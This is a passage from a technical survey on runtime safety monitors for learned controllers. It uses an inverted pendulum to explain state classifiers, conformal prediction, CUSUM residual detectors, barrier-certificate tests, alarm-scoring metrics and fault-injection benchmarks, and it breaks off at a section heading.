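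If the monitor raises no alarm, and the model and its bounds are right, at least one command sequence would keep the pendulum safe over the horizon, but the controller may not use it. Chen and Sankaranarayanan acknowledge this drawback and suggest restricting the search to commands that the real controller might issue. Without this restriction, their monitor gives almost no warning of a controller that pushes the wrong way. It also misses a dead motor, because its calculations still treat full torque as available.

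### Training a network to recognise dangerous states

Reachability calculations for nonlinear plants can take far too long to run during operation. *Neural State Classification*, the method of Phan and colleagues, does the slow calculations beforehand to label states as safe or dangerous, and trains a neural network to imitate the labels. The trained network takes a state and produces a number F(x), and the monitor raises an alarm when

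F(x) ≥ c

for a chosen threshold c. The network answers in about a millisecond however complicated the plant is.

The labels come from a simulator if the plant's starting state fully determines its behaviour. Otherwise they come from a solver, which first tries to prove that failure is impossible from that state. If it can't, it tries to prove that failure is possible. Dangerous states can be rare, so Phan and colleagues also run the equations backwards from unsafe states to collect more dangerous ones. They can add plant parameters such as mass to the network's inputs, which lets one network cover a range of poles if somebody measures the mass of the pole in use.

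On six benchmark systems, Phan and colleagues' best classifiers labelled between 99.25 and 99.98 percent of test states correctly. The share of missed dangerous states ranged from zero to 0.33 percent. Lowering the threshold makes the monitor miss fewer dangerous states but raise more false alarms. The researchers also searched for missed states and retrained the network on them, which lowered the highest miss rate to 0.15 percent.

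These miss rates are shares of all test states, including the safe ones. If half the test states are dangerous, a miss rate of 0.33 percent means the network misses 0.66 percent of the dangerous states. If only one in twenty is dangerous, the same miss rate means it misses 6.6 percent of them.

The importance of a miss also depends on where it occurs. Suppose test states for the example pendulum are spread evenly over z from −0.5 to 0.5, and the network's only errors are dangerous states just past the limit of 0.204. A miss rate of 0.33 percent would shift the alarm boundary by less than 0.002, a gap that a falling rod crosses in about 3 milliseconds. Misses scattered in pockets would matter more if the pendulum stayed in one of them, yet the overall miss rate could be the same. Phan and colleagues provide statistical tests of whether a classifier meets a stated accuracy, but these apply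 to states drawn in the same way as the test states, and a real pendulum under a particular controller may spend its time in different states.

*Neural predictive monitoring* extends the method by letting the monitor reject predictions that are too uncertain. It does this with *conformal prediction*, which compares each new case with labelled examples that the network has not trained on. For every such calibration example, the tester records a score that is high when the network gave the true label a low probability. For a new state, the monitor computes the score that each label, "safe" and "dangerous", would have. It then calculates

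p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration examples)

and discards the label if p is at most ε, the permitted error rate. With 999 calibration examples and ε = 0.01, it discards a label when no more than nine calibration scores are as high. If one label remains, the monitor acts on it. If both remain, the prediction is uncertain, and a cautious monitor raises an alarm or passes the state to a slower, exact calculation. If neither remains, the state is unlike the calibration examples. On the pendulum, one would expect most of the uncertain cases to be near |z| = 0.204, where the alarm is most urgent.

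The method discards the true label with probability at most ε, provided that the new state comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples. This bound is an average over all states. If 5 percent of states are dangerous and the method is always right about the safe ones, an overall error rate of 1 percent still allows it to be wrong about a fifth of the dangerous ones. Calibrating the two labels separately fixes this problem. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the related objection that a conformal monitor's guarantee does not control false alarms when the monitor checks repeatedly during a run and can stop at any moment.

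Randomness in the plant can also be a problem. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that combined neural risk estimates with conformal prediction on simulated aircraft landings, robots avoiding each other and a board game, all of which involve chance. Its accuracy was very poor, and they attribute this to the monitor being designed for deterministic plants. They were comparing it with their own method, so somebody else should repeat the test, but their explanation is plausible. In a deterministic simulation of the pendulum, each state has one correct label. With gusts or sensor noise, the same measured state may lead to a fall in one run and not in another, so a monitor can at best estimate the probability of a fall.

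Of the pendulum's possible failures, a state classifier is most likely to miss excessive feedback delay. It makes the same prediction for two rods with the same angle and speed, even if one controller is using fresh measurements and the other is using measurements 0.4 seconds old. If all the training labels came from simulations without delay, the monitor will not raise an alarm until the growing swings reach states that are dangerous even without delay.

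### Comparing the plant with its model

The methods so far judge how dangerous the current state is. *Residual detectors* look for faults instead, by predicting the next measurement and comparing the prediction with what the sensor then reports. Their inputs are the measurements and the commands. For the example pendulum, with a time step Δt, the predicted angular velocity is

predicted ω = ω + Δt × (λ² θ + T / (m l²))

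and the *residual* r is the measured value minus the predicted one, divided by the typical size of the prediction error when nothing is wrong.

A single large residual may be noise. The *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence over time:

S = max(0, previous S + r − k)

The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k makes the sum drift back towards zero while the plant is healthy. A second sum, with the sign of r reversed, detects errors in the other direction.

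Suppose the pendulum's motor stops producing torque while the controller is commanding 0.5 N·m, about the torque needed to stop z growing from 0.05. At 50 measurements a second, the missing torque changes the angular velocity by 0.01 radians per second in each step. Assume the typical prediction error is also 0.01, so that the fault shifts r by 1, and set k to 0.5. If errors are independent and normally distributed, standard approximations give an average detection delay of 0.2 seconds for h = 5, but a healthy pendulum would set off a false alarm about every 9 seconds. With h = 10, false alarms come about every 24 minutes, but the delay rises to 0.41 seconds, nearly all of the 0.45 seconds that the example rod has.

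CUSUM guarantees an average time between false alarms, but the guarantee depends on assumptions about the noise. In practice, testers usually set the threshold from recordings of healthy runs. Cao and colleagues left CUSUM out of their main comparison partly because it needs such calibration data and their own method doesn't.

CUSUM detects slow sensor drift well, while an envelope monitor using the same sensor cannot detect it. With the previous section's drift of a tenth of a degree per second and h = 10, the residuals would trigger an alarm after about 18 seconds, about 40 seconds before the rod falls.

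When nobody has a reliable equation for the plant, engineers can learn a model from recorded data. A common choice is an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained separately on the same task, whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. If μ is the average of their predictions for the next measurement y, s is the spread between them and σ is the usual measurement noise, the monitor can raise an alarm when

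|y − μ| / √(σ² + s²) > h

If h is set at the level that only 1 percent of healthy steps exceed, a monitor running at 50 steps a second gives a false alarm every two seconds on average, so it still has to accumulate evidence over several steps. Dividing by the spread also makes the monitor less sensitive in unfamiliar conditions, because a large error produces only a moderate score where the networks disagree strongly. Some designs therefore raise a separate alarm when s is large. Neither alarm will help if all the networks have learned the same mistake from the same data.

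Residual detectors miss failures in which the plant behaves as predicted. If a bad controller pushes the pole over or drives the cart off the end of its track, the motion still matches the model's equations, so the residuals stay small. A harmless fault can also set off the alarm, such as a slightly heavier pole that the controller handles easily.

### Testing a learned safety certificate while the system runs

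Cao and colleagues monitor a claim about the system's safety. A *barrier certificate* is a function B that gives every state a number. B must never be negative, it must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and from any safe state its expected value at the next step must be no higher than its current value. If all three conditions hold, the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most B's starting value. For example, a system that starts at B = 0.05 has at most a 5 percent chance of becoming unsafe.

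Engineers increasingly train a neural network to serve as B. They can build the first two requirements into the network, but the third may fail for states that the training data didn't cover, or after the plant has changed. The monitor tests the third requirement on the measured states as they arrive.

The test works like a series of bets that B will rise. At each step, the monitor chooses a betting fraction b before it sees the next measurement. Let δ be the change in B over the step. The monitor multiplies its accumulated evidence E, which starts at 1, by a *betting factor*:

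new E = E × (1 + b δ)

If the certificate is valid, B is not expected to rise, so the expected betting factor is at most 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of E ever reaching 1/α is at most α. The monitor therefore raises an alarm when E reaches 1/α. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20, and the chance of a false alarm in a run is at most 5 percent, however long the run lasts. The guarantee doesn't require a model of the plant or any calibration data.

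E must not become negative, which limits the bets. Keeping b at or below 1/B is always enough to ensure this, since B can't fall below zero. Cao and colleagues adapt b to recent changes in B by dividing a sum of those changes, weighted towards the latest, by a similarly weighted sum of their squares. When B has been falling, b becomes zero, so the monitor loses no evidence during that time. They compare this rule with a simpler one that always sets b to 1/B, which makes E equal to the current value of B divided by its starting value.

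They tested both rules on three simulated systems, none of which is a pendulum: a one-dimensional polynomial system, a Van der Pol oscillator, and another oscillator controlled by a neural network. The first two had valid certificates, but a disturbance added from step 100 invalidated the Van der Pol certificate. The third system's learned certificate was wrong from the start. They ran 1,000 simulations of 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. With α = 0.05 and a constant threshold, the results were as follows.

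| System | Certificate | Highest alarm rate from any starting state (adaptive / simple) | Starting states with an alarm rate above 5% (adaptive / simple) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | Valid | 0.9% / 4.8% | 0% / 0% |
| Van der Pol | Valid | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Van der Pol with disturbance | Invalid | 92.0% / 100% | 82.1% / 18.1% |
| Neural-network oscillator | Invalid | 96.3% / 69.4% | 79.0% / 24.0% |

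The false-alarm rates stayed below the mathematically guaranteed limit of 5 percent. The adaptive rule also detected the invalid certificates from many more starting states. But it was slow on the neural-network oscillator, where the evidence took about 300 of the 400 steps to reach the threshold. In a separate experiment on that system, with a threshold set higher early in a run, 42.9 percent of runs became unsafe without the monitor. Stopping each run at the first alarm reduced this to 22.7 percent, so about half of the unsafe runs became unsafe before the monitor could stop them.

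A correct alarm here may have nothing to do with an approaching failure. In the same experiment, about 47 percent of the disturbed Van der Pol oscillator's runs triggered an alarm, but none became unsafe. The alarms were correct because the certificate was no longer valid. A system with a valid certificate can also fail, with a probability of up to B at the start, and the monitor then has no reason to raise an alarm. Cao and colleagues state that they are testing the certificate, not predicting failures.

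Suppose a fault on a pendulum makes B rise by 0.02 at every step, and the betting fraction is 5. The usual cap of 1/B would force a smaller bet if B went above 0.2, so to keep the fraction at 5, assume also that B never falls by more than 0.2 in one step. Each step then multiplies the evidence by 1.1, so the evidence passes 20 after 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds at 50 steps a second. At 0.44 seconds, it is only about 8. The false-alarm guarantee holds, but the alarm comes too late for a rod that becomes unrecoverable after 0.45 seconds.

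Larger bets would help. With b = 7.3, the evidence reaches 20 in 22 steps, or 0.44 seconds. This is just before the limit, but it leaves no time for a fallback. Larger bets also lose more evidence whenever B falls, so they work less well when the measurements are noisy.

A barrier built from the pendulum's own equation has the same problem. Let B be (z/0.204)², which reaches 1 when the rod becomes unrecoverable. Without noise, a sound controller makes z shrink, so B is a valid certificate. If the motor fails when z is 0.05, B starts at 0.06 and rises at every step. With the largest bets the cap allows, E equals B divided by 0.06, which is only about 17 when B reaches 1, so no betting rule that respects the cap can bring E to 20 before the rod becomes unrecoverable.

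The alternative is to accept more false alarms. Cao and colleagues describe an "impatient" threshold that starts low and rises during the run. With their settings for a 400-step run, it would bring the alarm in the constant-rise example forward from 0.64 to 0.44 seconds, but raise the bound on the false-alarm rate from 5 to 13.6 percent. They also prove that if a threshold that follows a fixed schedule ever drops below 1/α, the false-alarm rate exceeds α for some evidence process.

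On a pendulum, the barrier test therefore works best for gradual problems, such as a motor that weakens over several minutes, if they make B rise often enough for evidence to build up. It is likely to miss a sudden fall. It can also miss a biased sensor, because it calculates B from the measured state. If the rod is held steadily at the wrong angle, B may stay low and constant until shortly before the rod falls.

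## What counts as a correct alarm and how alarms are scored

Testers judge an alarm against a *ground truth*, the label that records what was happening at the time. Benchmarks for safety monitors use three kinds of label, which record whether part of the system has a fault, whether the situation is out-of-distribution, and whether a failure is coming. Benchmarks often merge these labels, although an alarm can be correct under one and incorrect under another.

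Suppose a technician replaces the example pendulum's one-kilogram weight with a half-kilogram one. The controller learned on the heavier weight but copes well with the lighter one. Gravity now exerts half the torque while the motor is unchanged, so the rod can recover from rest at a lean of up to about 24 degrees, twice the previous limit. A residual detector will probably raise an alarm anyway, because each push of the motor has twice the predicted effect. With a torque of 0.5 N·m and 50 measurements a second, the angular velocity differs from the prediction by 0.01 radians per second at each step. The dead motor in the previous section produced an error of the same size in the opposite direction.

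This alarm is correct under the out-of-distribution label. It is false under the failure label, because the rod is safer than before, and under the fault label, because nothing is broken. If half of the original weight had fallen off by accident, the alarm would be correct under the fault label. The rod would move in the same way from then on, however, so a monitor that measures only angle, speed and torque cannot tell the two cases apart.

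| What happens to the pendulum | Fault | Out-of-distribution | Failure coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technician fits a lighter weight | No | Yes | No |
| Half of the weight falls off | Yes | Yes | No |
| A shove like those in training takes z to 0.25 | No | No | Yes |
| The motor dies when z is 0.05 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A benchmark that contains only dead motors cannot distinguish the three labels, and a monitor for any of them could get a perfect score.

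### The cart-pole under unfamiliar conditions

The cart-pole experiment by Lin and colleagues shows how much unfamiliarity can differ from danger. They trained a small neural controller by *deep Q-learning*, in which a network learns to estimate the future reward of each action, here a push to the left or right. They then tested it with different gravity and different poles.

For each setting, Lin and colleagues compared three averages over the 100 runs. The reward is the number of steps in which the pole and the cart stay within their limits, and they treat it as the ground truth for safety. The likelihood measures how closely a run resembles runs from the training environment. The robustness value measures how far a run stays from breaking the safety rule.

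The rule is a formula in *signal temporal logic*, a notation for requirements on measurements over time. It requires the pole's angle θ and the cart's position x to stay within the usual limits of 12 degrees and 2.4 units for 20 steps. To get the robustness value ρ, one takes the smaller of the two remaining margins at each step, and then the smallest result over all the steps:

ρ = min over the 20 steps of min(12 − |θ|, 2.4 − |x|)

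A positive value means that the run obeyed the rule, and a negative value means that it broke the rule. (The formula in the paper has the index of the angular velocity where the angle belongs, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

The likelihood peaked only at the training settings. At many other settings it fell sharply while the robustness value stayed high, so an alarm based on likelihood would have interrupted a controller that was still working.

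However, the comparison gives the robustness value an advantage. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it measures the same thing as the reward in this example, so it was bound to follow the reward more closely than the likelihood did. They also calculated it from completed runs, whereas a monitor would have to predict it. The likelihood fell steeply partly because each run contains many numbers. A 20-step cart-pole run consists of 80, and if these were independent and normally distributed, shifting each by half a standard deviation would cut the typical likelihood by a factor of more than 20,000.

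The formula also mixes degrees with units of distance. Since the cart's margin cannot exceed 2.4, the pole has no effect on ρ until it leans more than 9.6 degrees. If a run's largest lean is 7 degrees and its cart strays 0.5 units, ρ is 1.9 and comes from the cart, although the pole came proportionally closer to its limit. Dividing each margin by its limit would fix this. Averaging ρ across runs can also hide failures. If 90 runs have a ρ of 2 and ten fail with a ρ of −0.1, the average is still 1.79.

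### When an unfamiliar condition deserves an alarm

An alarm for unfamiliar conditions can still be useful, because a monitor that predicts failures may be wrong under those conditions. With the 1.5-kilogram weight from the earlier example, the limit on z is only 0.136, so a monitor built for the old weight will classify a rod at z = 0.15 as safe even though it can't be recovered. A residual detector could pick up the extra weight during ordinary balancing, well before the rod leans dangerously.

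In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues prefer to score monitors on whether they catch the system's actual errors. They still want testers to include every kind of unfamiliar input that a safety analysis identifies, because a monitor may catch errors well under one condition and badly under another.

There is some evidence that unfamiliarity is a useful warning sign. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) compared several monitors on a vision system for landing aircraft. In its first experiment, the monitor for unfamiliar images improved safety about as much as the others while rejecting far fewer good images. It lost that advantage when the researchers corrupted the images.

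Whether an alarm should be labeled correct depends on what happens after it. An alarm for a harmless, lighter weight wastes a few minutes if it only prompts a technician to check the weight, but it wastes a whole run if it shuts down the experiment. A tester should score these two kinds of alarm separately, even when one monitor produces both.

### Misses, false alarms and precision

Suppose a tester runs the pendulum 1,000 times and records the monitor's alarms without acting on them. The rod falls in 100 runs. The monitor raises an alarm before the fall in 90 of those, and in 45 of the 900 runs in which the rod stays up.

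The *miss rate* is the share of failing runs without an alarm, here 10 percent. The remaining 90 percent is the *detection rate*, or recall. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of healthy runs with an alarm, here 5 percent. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, here 90 out of 135, or 67 percent.

Most monitors calculate a danger score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. The *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen failing run has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. This area is 0.5 for a monitor that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect monitor.

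This area is convenient because it doesn't depend on the threshold, but whoever installs the monitor has to choose one. A monitor that gives 2 percent of healthy runs higher scores than any failing run, and ranks all the others correctly, has an area of 0.98. Yet it detects no failures at any threshold that keeps false alarms below 2 percent. A monitor that ranks runs well can also perform badly if its threshold is badly chosen, as with the one in *RESCUE* that separated failing runs from healthy ones well but had five times the intended rate of false alarms.

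The unit used to count false alarms matters as much as the threshold. A monitor running at 50 steps a second checks 180,000 steps an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per step produces 180 false alarms an hour. If the errors are independent, about 39 percent of healthy ten-second runs will contain at least one false alarm. In practice, false alarms often come in bursts, so a tester should report the number of separate alarms per hour as well as the rate per step.

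Precision also depends on how often the system fails. Suppose a monitor detects 99 percent of failing runs and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of healthy ones. If half of 100,000 runs fail, it raises 49,500 correct alarms and 500 false ones, so its precision is 99 percent. If only 100 of those runs fail, the same monitor raises 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so its precision is about 9 percent and an operator who responds to every alarm will usually find nothing wrong.

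Benchmarks usually contain many failures because testers inject faults rather than wait for them. A precision figure from such a benchmark doesn't apply to a system that rarely fails. The miss and false-alarm rates apply better, if the benchmark's failing and healthy runs resemble those in real use. Anyone with an estimate of the real failure rate can then calculate the precision from these rates. For the monitor above to reach 50 percent precision when one run in a thousand fails, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1 percent.

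One of the scores in Ferreira and colleagues' survey is the detection rate at the threshold where a monitor accepts 95 percent of valid inputs. If one input in a thousand were invalid, even a monitor that caught every invalid input at that threshold would have a precision of only about 2 percent.

### Alarms that come too late

A tester who checks only whether an alarm came before the fall will count many useless alarms as detections. Two measures help identify them. *Detection delay* is the time from the onset of the fault to the first alarm, and *lead time* is the time from the alarm until the system leaves the recoverable set.

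Suppose the example pendulum has a backup motor that needs 0.1 seconds to take over. If the main motor fails when z is 0.05, the rod becomes unrecoverable after 0.45 seconds, so the alarm has to come within 0.35 seconds. The CUSUM detector from the previous section had an average delay of 0.2 seconds at its lower threshold, which leaves enough time. At its higher threshold the average delay was 0.41 seconds, which leaves a lead time of 0.04 seconds and is usually too late.

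Some researchers measure the warning time up to the failure. In their later experiments with simulated cars, Lin and colleagues report "timeliness", the number of steps between an alarm and the violation of the safety rule. On the pendulum, this measure can include time after recovery has become impossible. In an earlier example, the rod was already unrecoverable 0.31 seconds before it reached 12 degrees, so an alarm at that moment has a timeliness of 0.31 seconds but no lead time.

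Average delays can also mislead because they leave out runs without an alarm. A monitor that catches only the most obvious faults may therefore look faster than one that also catches subtle faults but takes longer to do so. Reporting the share of failing runs in which an alarm came in time for the fallback avoids this problem, because a missed fault and a late alarm count equally against the monitor.

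### Failures that the fallback prevents

When the fallback is switched on, a correct alarm leads it to prevent the failure that would have confirmed the alarm. The monitor raises an alarm and the fallback steadies the rod, so a tester who labels runs by whether the rod fell will count the alarm as false. Under this scoring, a monitor with perfect alarms and a perfect fallback would have a precision of zero.

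A tester can determine whether an alarm was correct by replaying the simulation from the same state, with the same fault and random disturbances, but without letting alarms switch controllers. If the rod falls, the original alarm was correct and the fallback prevented a failure. If it stays up, the intervention was unnecessary. No two runs on a physical pendulum are identical, so there the tester can only compare failure rates over many runs with and without the fallback.

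Suppose the tester repeats every run in the 1,000-run example with the fallback on. Of the 90 failing runs with an alarm, the fallback saves 60 and acts too late in the other 30. The ten failures the monitor missed still end in a fall. Three of the 45 healthy runs with an alarm now also end in a fall, because the fallback succeeds from fewer states than the learned controller does. The monitor detected 90 percent of the failures, but the complete system prevented 60 percent of them and caused three new ones. Some of that prevention may be due to the fallback itself rather than the timing of the alarms. A comparison with interventions at matched times can show whether it is.

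### From image classifiers to system-level scores

Image recognition researchers faced the same labelling problems and developed scores for them. An early example is *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021), which tested three monitors on 79 datasets with unfamiliar images, such as those with new classes of object, heavy snow, damaged pixels or alterations meant to fool the classifier. When a monitor raised an alarm, the system discarded the classifier's answer.

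Each alarm received two scores. An alarm was correct by the "specific" score if the image was unfamiliar, and by the "overall" score if discarding the classifier's answer avoided a mistake. If the classifier correctly reads a snow-covered stop sign and the monitor rejects the image, the alarm is correct by the specific score and false by the overall score. Rejecting an image from a new class always counted as correct, because the classifier had no right answer to give.

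Besides miss rate, false-alarm rate, precision and recall, they used the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for a monitor that is always right, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. It is more informative than accuracy when failures are rare, because a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.9 percent accurate if one run in a thousand fails. They also measured memory and computing time. One monitor needed about 0.22 seconds per image, long enough for z on the example pendulum to double.

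The researchers concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one, but individual results varied widely. One monitor's coefficient ranged from 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow to −0.28 on the same signs in thick fog. On ordinary traffic signs, adding a monitor lowered the whole system's coefficient from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.64, because the monitors discarded so many correct answers. The classifier was small and old-fashioned, and the researchers had to choose some of the thresholds themselves, so better tuning might have helped. We can learn little about today's monitors from these results, but the double scoring is still useful.

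A year later, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three scores for the complete system:

Safety Gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it

Residual Hazard = safety of an error-free system − safety with the monitor

Availability Cost = mission reward without the monitor − mission reward with it

The tester has to define "safety" and "mission reward" for the application. For the pendulum, a run can score 1 for safety if the rod stays up and 1 for mission reward if the learned controller finishes the run. In the example, falls drop from 100 to 43, so Safety Gain is 0.057 and Residual Hazard is 0.043, which add up to 0.1, the hazard without a monitor. The learned controller finishes 855 runs instead of 900, so Availability Cost is 0.045.

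A monitor can score well under one set of definitions and poorly under another. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with a pedestrian detector and an emergency brake, and ran the same scene 53 times with different faults in the camera image. They first scored the monitor on whether it caught the detector's mistakes in individual frames, and then on accidents and driving time.

| What was scored | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
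|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in individual frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

By the second measure, the monitor prevented only half of the accidents and reduced the car's availability by 80 percent. The accident figure is imprecise because it is based on about eight accidents (15 percent of 53 runs), of which the monitor prevented four. The loss of availability would have been smaller if the car could have started again after braking, but the simulation ended each run once the brake engaged, so a single false alarm early in a run lost all the remaining driving time.

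False alarms can also reduce safety. In another of their experiments, a monitor checked possible emergency landing sites for a drone. It removed about 80 percent of the hazard when judged site by site, but only about a third when judged by the site the drone finally chose, because it sometimes rejected a good site when no other was available. In the example, the pendulum's fallback caused three falls for a similar reason.

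More recently, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applied these scores to a monitor for a car's perception system. In the aircraft-landing study, the combined monitors correctly rejected about half of the images that led to errors, with an Availability Cost of about 0.3.

### Trivial and mislabelled anomalies

Residual detectors for the pendulum are closely related to *time-series anomaly detectors*, which look for unusual stretches in any recorded measurements, such as server loads or heartbeats. Researchers in that field have larger benchmarks and have argued about them for years. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (Wu and Keogh, 2020) examined popular collections from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and a research laboratory, and concluded that much of the field's apparent progress might be an illusion.

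Wu and Keogh called many of the anomalies trivial, meaning that one line of basic code could find them. A typical line flags any jump between neighbouring values that exceeds a constant. Such lines solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 series. Wu and Keogh searched for the best constants separately for each series, with the answers available, so no fixed line of code would do so well on new data. Even so, a score of 90 percent on this collection does not show that a detector needs to be complicated.

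Some labels were also doubtful. In one Yahoo series, only part of a flat stretch is labelled as an anomaly. Numenta's record of taxi demand in New York has five labelled anomalies, including Christmas and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven more events that seemed equally unusual, such as Independence Day, and a detector that flagged them would score lower. They concede that the people who labelled the data may have had information that the recordings lack.

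In some NASA series, a single anomaly fills more than half of the test data, although real anomalies are rare. In the Yahoo data, many anomalies come near the end of a series, so a program that always picks the last point has a good chance of being right. Wu and Keogh recommended abandoning all four collections and published a new archive in which each series contains exactly one anomaly and the detector only has to locate it.

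Other researchers dispute parts of this. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) suggests that late anomalies may be intrinsic to the problem, because systems usually run normally and then fail. *PaAno* (2026) calls the restriction to one anomaly per series an unrealistic benchmark assumption. The restriction has a more serious drawback for safety monitors, because a detector built to find exactly one anomaly per series never has to decide whether to raise an alarm, so the test cannot measure false alarms on healthy runs. Wu and Keogh accept that testers should measure false alarms separately.

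For their 2024 benchmark, TSB-AD, Liu and Paparrizos chose to repair the old collections. According to *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026), they removed series with labelling errors, biases or too little context. *Patch-based Memory Gate Model in Time Series Foundation Model* (2025) reports that the benchmark's single-variable part kept 259 of Yahoo's 367 series, 28 of Numenta's 58, and 228 of the 250 in the archive Wu and Keogh proposed as a replacement. The criticism of the old data evidently had merit, and the replacement also needed some cleaning.

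*European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (2024) addresses triviality by including simple algorithms for comparison and letting testers score the harder anomalies separately. Before Wu and Keogh's paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015) had already compared detectors with a trivial one and found that most were only marginally better.

Scoring rules can inflate results even when the labels are right. *PaAno* criticises *point adjustment*, a common rule under which one alarm anywhere in an anomalous stretch counts as detecting every step of it. In a recording of 5,000 steps with a single anomaly 500 steps long, a monitor that raises alarms at random on 1 percent of steps has a 99 percent chance of hitting the anomaly at least once. If it does, all 500 steps count as detected, against about 45 false alarms elsewhere, so the monitor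 scores perfect recall and about 92 percent precision. The rule also gives full credit for an alarm on the last step of the anomaly, when an inverted pendulum would already have fallen.

A pendulum benchmark can have the same flaws. If every injected fault makes the rod jerk, a threshold on the change in speed will catch them all, and the benchmark cannot show whether a neural monitor is any better. Comparing against a few one-line monitors, such as thresholds on the angle and on z, would reveal this. The faults can still be important if the threshold on z does well, since z is the right quantity to watch when the sensors and the model are accurate.

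Labels are more reliable on a simulated pendulum, because the tester knows exactly when each fault begins. However, a fault may have no effect at first. If the motor fails while the rod is balanced and the controller is commanding no torque, the measurements match those from a working motor until the controller next commands torque. No monitor could detect the fault from these measurements, yet the fault label is already positive and the detection delay is growing. The tester can replay the run without the fault to find the first step at which the measurements differ, and report the delay from that step as well.

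## How faults are injected and what published benchmarks found

Real faults are rare and their exact starting times are seldom known, so people who test monitors create faults themselves. The tester first chooses a plant and controller and keeps them unchanged, because changing either would change what counts as normal. The tester then records runs without faults, using some to fit the monitors (for example, to train a network that predicts the next measurement) and others to set the alarm thresholds. Next, the tester chooses a fault, its severity and its onset, starts a new run, switches the fault on at the onset and saves the measurements and commands. The tester labels each time step as before or after the onset, which takes no judgement because the onset was chosen in advance. Finally, the tester runs every monitor on the same recordings and compares the monitors' scores with the labels.

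Small choices at any of these steps can determine which monitor scores best, as the published benchmarks show. Researchers designed several of them to fix a flaw in earlier ones.

### Replayed and live faults

The quickest way to inject a sensor fault is to edit a recording. This works only if the controller's reaction to the fault doesn't matter.

Suppose the tester imitates the earlier 2-degree sensor bias by editing a recording of a balanced rod. The edited readings stay 2 degrees to the right, with almost no torque. In a live run, as calculated earlier, the controller makes the rod lean 4 degrees to the left and holds it there with a steady torque, so the edited recording has the rod on the wrong side and leaves out the torque. With a 7-degree bias, the live rod falls but the recorded rod stays up, so the recording would be useless for testing predictions of failure.

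A residual detector would get the same error signal either way, because in the linear model a bias of b makes the measured acceleration differ from the predicted one by λ²b, whatever the controller does. But a monitor that has learned which combinations of angle and torque are normal would get quite different inputs from the two versions. Editing is safe for any monitor if the controller never uses the faulty reading, for example when the fault is in a spare sensor that only the monitor reads.

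Testers need a live run to inject motor faults and changes to the plant, because each state depends on the one before it. If a tester represented a motor failure by setting the torque to zero in an old recording, the recorded rod would still recover as if the motor worked, and every state after the fault began would be wrong.

### The benchmarks of 2021

The simplest design changes the plant for the whole run. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for the cart-pole, the pendulum and the video game Pong. They multiplied or divided settings such as gravity, mass and motor force by up to 10 on the cart-pole and up to 20 on the pendulum, and corrupted the images in Pong. They then selected the versions in which the trained controller failed and used them to test three ways of measuring how uncertain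 the controller's own network was, such as training several copies and checking how much they disagreed.

On the cart-pole, the highest area under the ROC curve was 0.993, which a group of networks reached in the best of five trials with a pole four times the normal length. The average across those trials was 0.883. On the pendulum, the best single trial reached only 0.727, with gravity at five times normal. That was a large change, since the motor could then hold the rod still only within a few degrees of vertical.

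This design could not measure detection delay because the plant was abnormal from the first step. It also left out the altered plants that the controller could still control, so it could not test whether a monitor would raise unnecessary alarms on them.

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, avoided both problems by starting each run normally and introducing a mild fault at a random moment. For each of seven simulated systems, including the cart-pole, they recorded 10,000 normal runs and 1,000 runs with each of eight faults. Four faults affected the sensors (noise, a reading stuck at zero, a wrong calibration factor and slow drift). The other four changed the motion through wind from either side, different gravity, or different masses, lengths or engine power. The controller received the faulty readings during the run.

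The faults were chosen to have mild effects because a controller that fails at once is easy to catch. The cart-pole controller normally balanced for all 500 steps and averaged between 405 and 448 steps with a fault. But some of the faults themselves were large. The cart-pole noise had a standard deviation of 2 in the simulator's units, while the pole's 12-degree limit is only 0.21 radians. If the noise was in the angle reading, almost any check would have detected it.

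Danesh and Fern's detectors predicted future measurements and scored the prediction errors. On the cart-pole, their main detector had an ROC area of 0.98 for sensor faults and 0.84 for faults in the motion. On all seven systems, the four detectors they tried were better on average at detecting sensor faults. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead instead of one made slow sensor drift easier to detect but a reading stuck at zero harder to detect.

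The main detector had a reported delay of only about five steps for sensor faults on the cart-pole, but it also raised false alarms on 17 percent of normal steps. If those alarms were spread evenly at random, the next one would come after five or six steps on average, so a detector that did not respond to faults at all would have had about the same delay. Danesh and Fern acknowledge that false alarms would have to fall by orders of magnitude for practical use.

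### Noise that lasts

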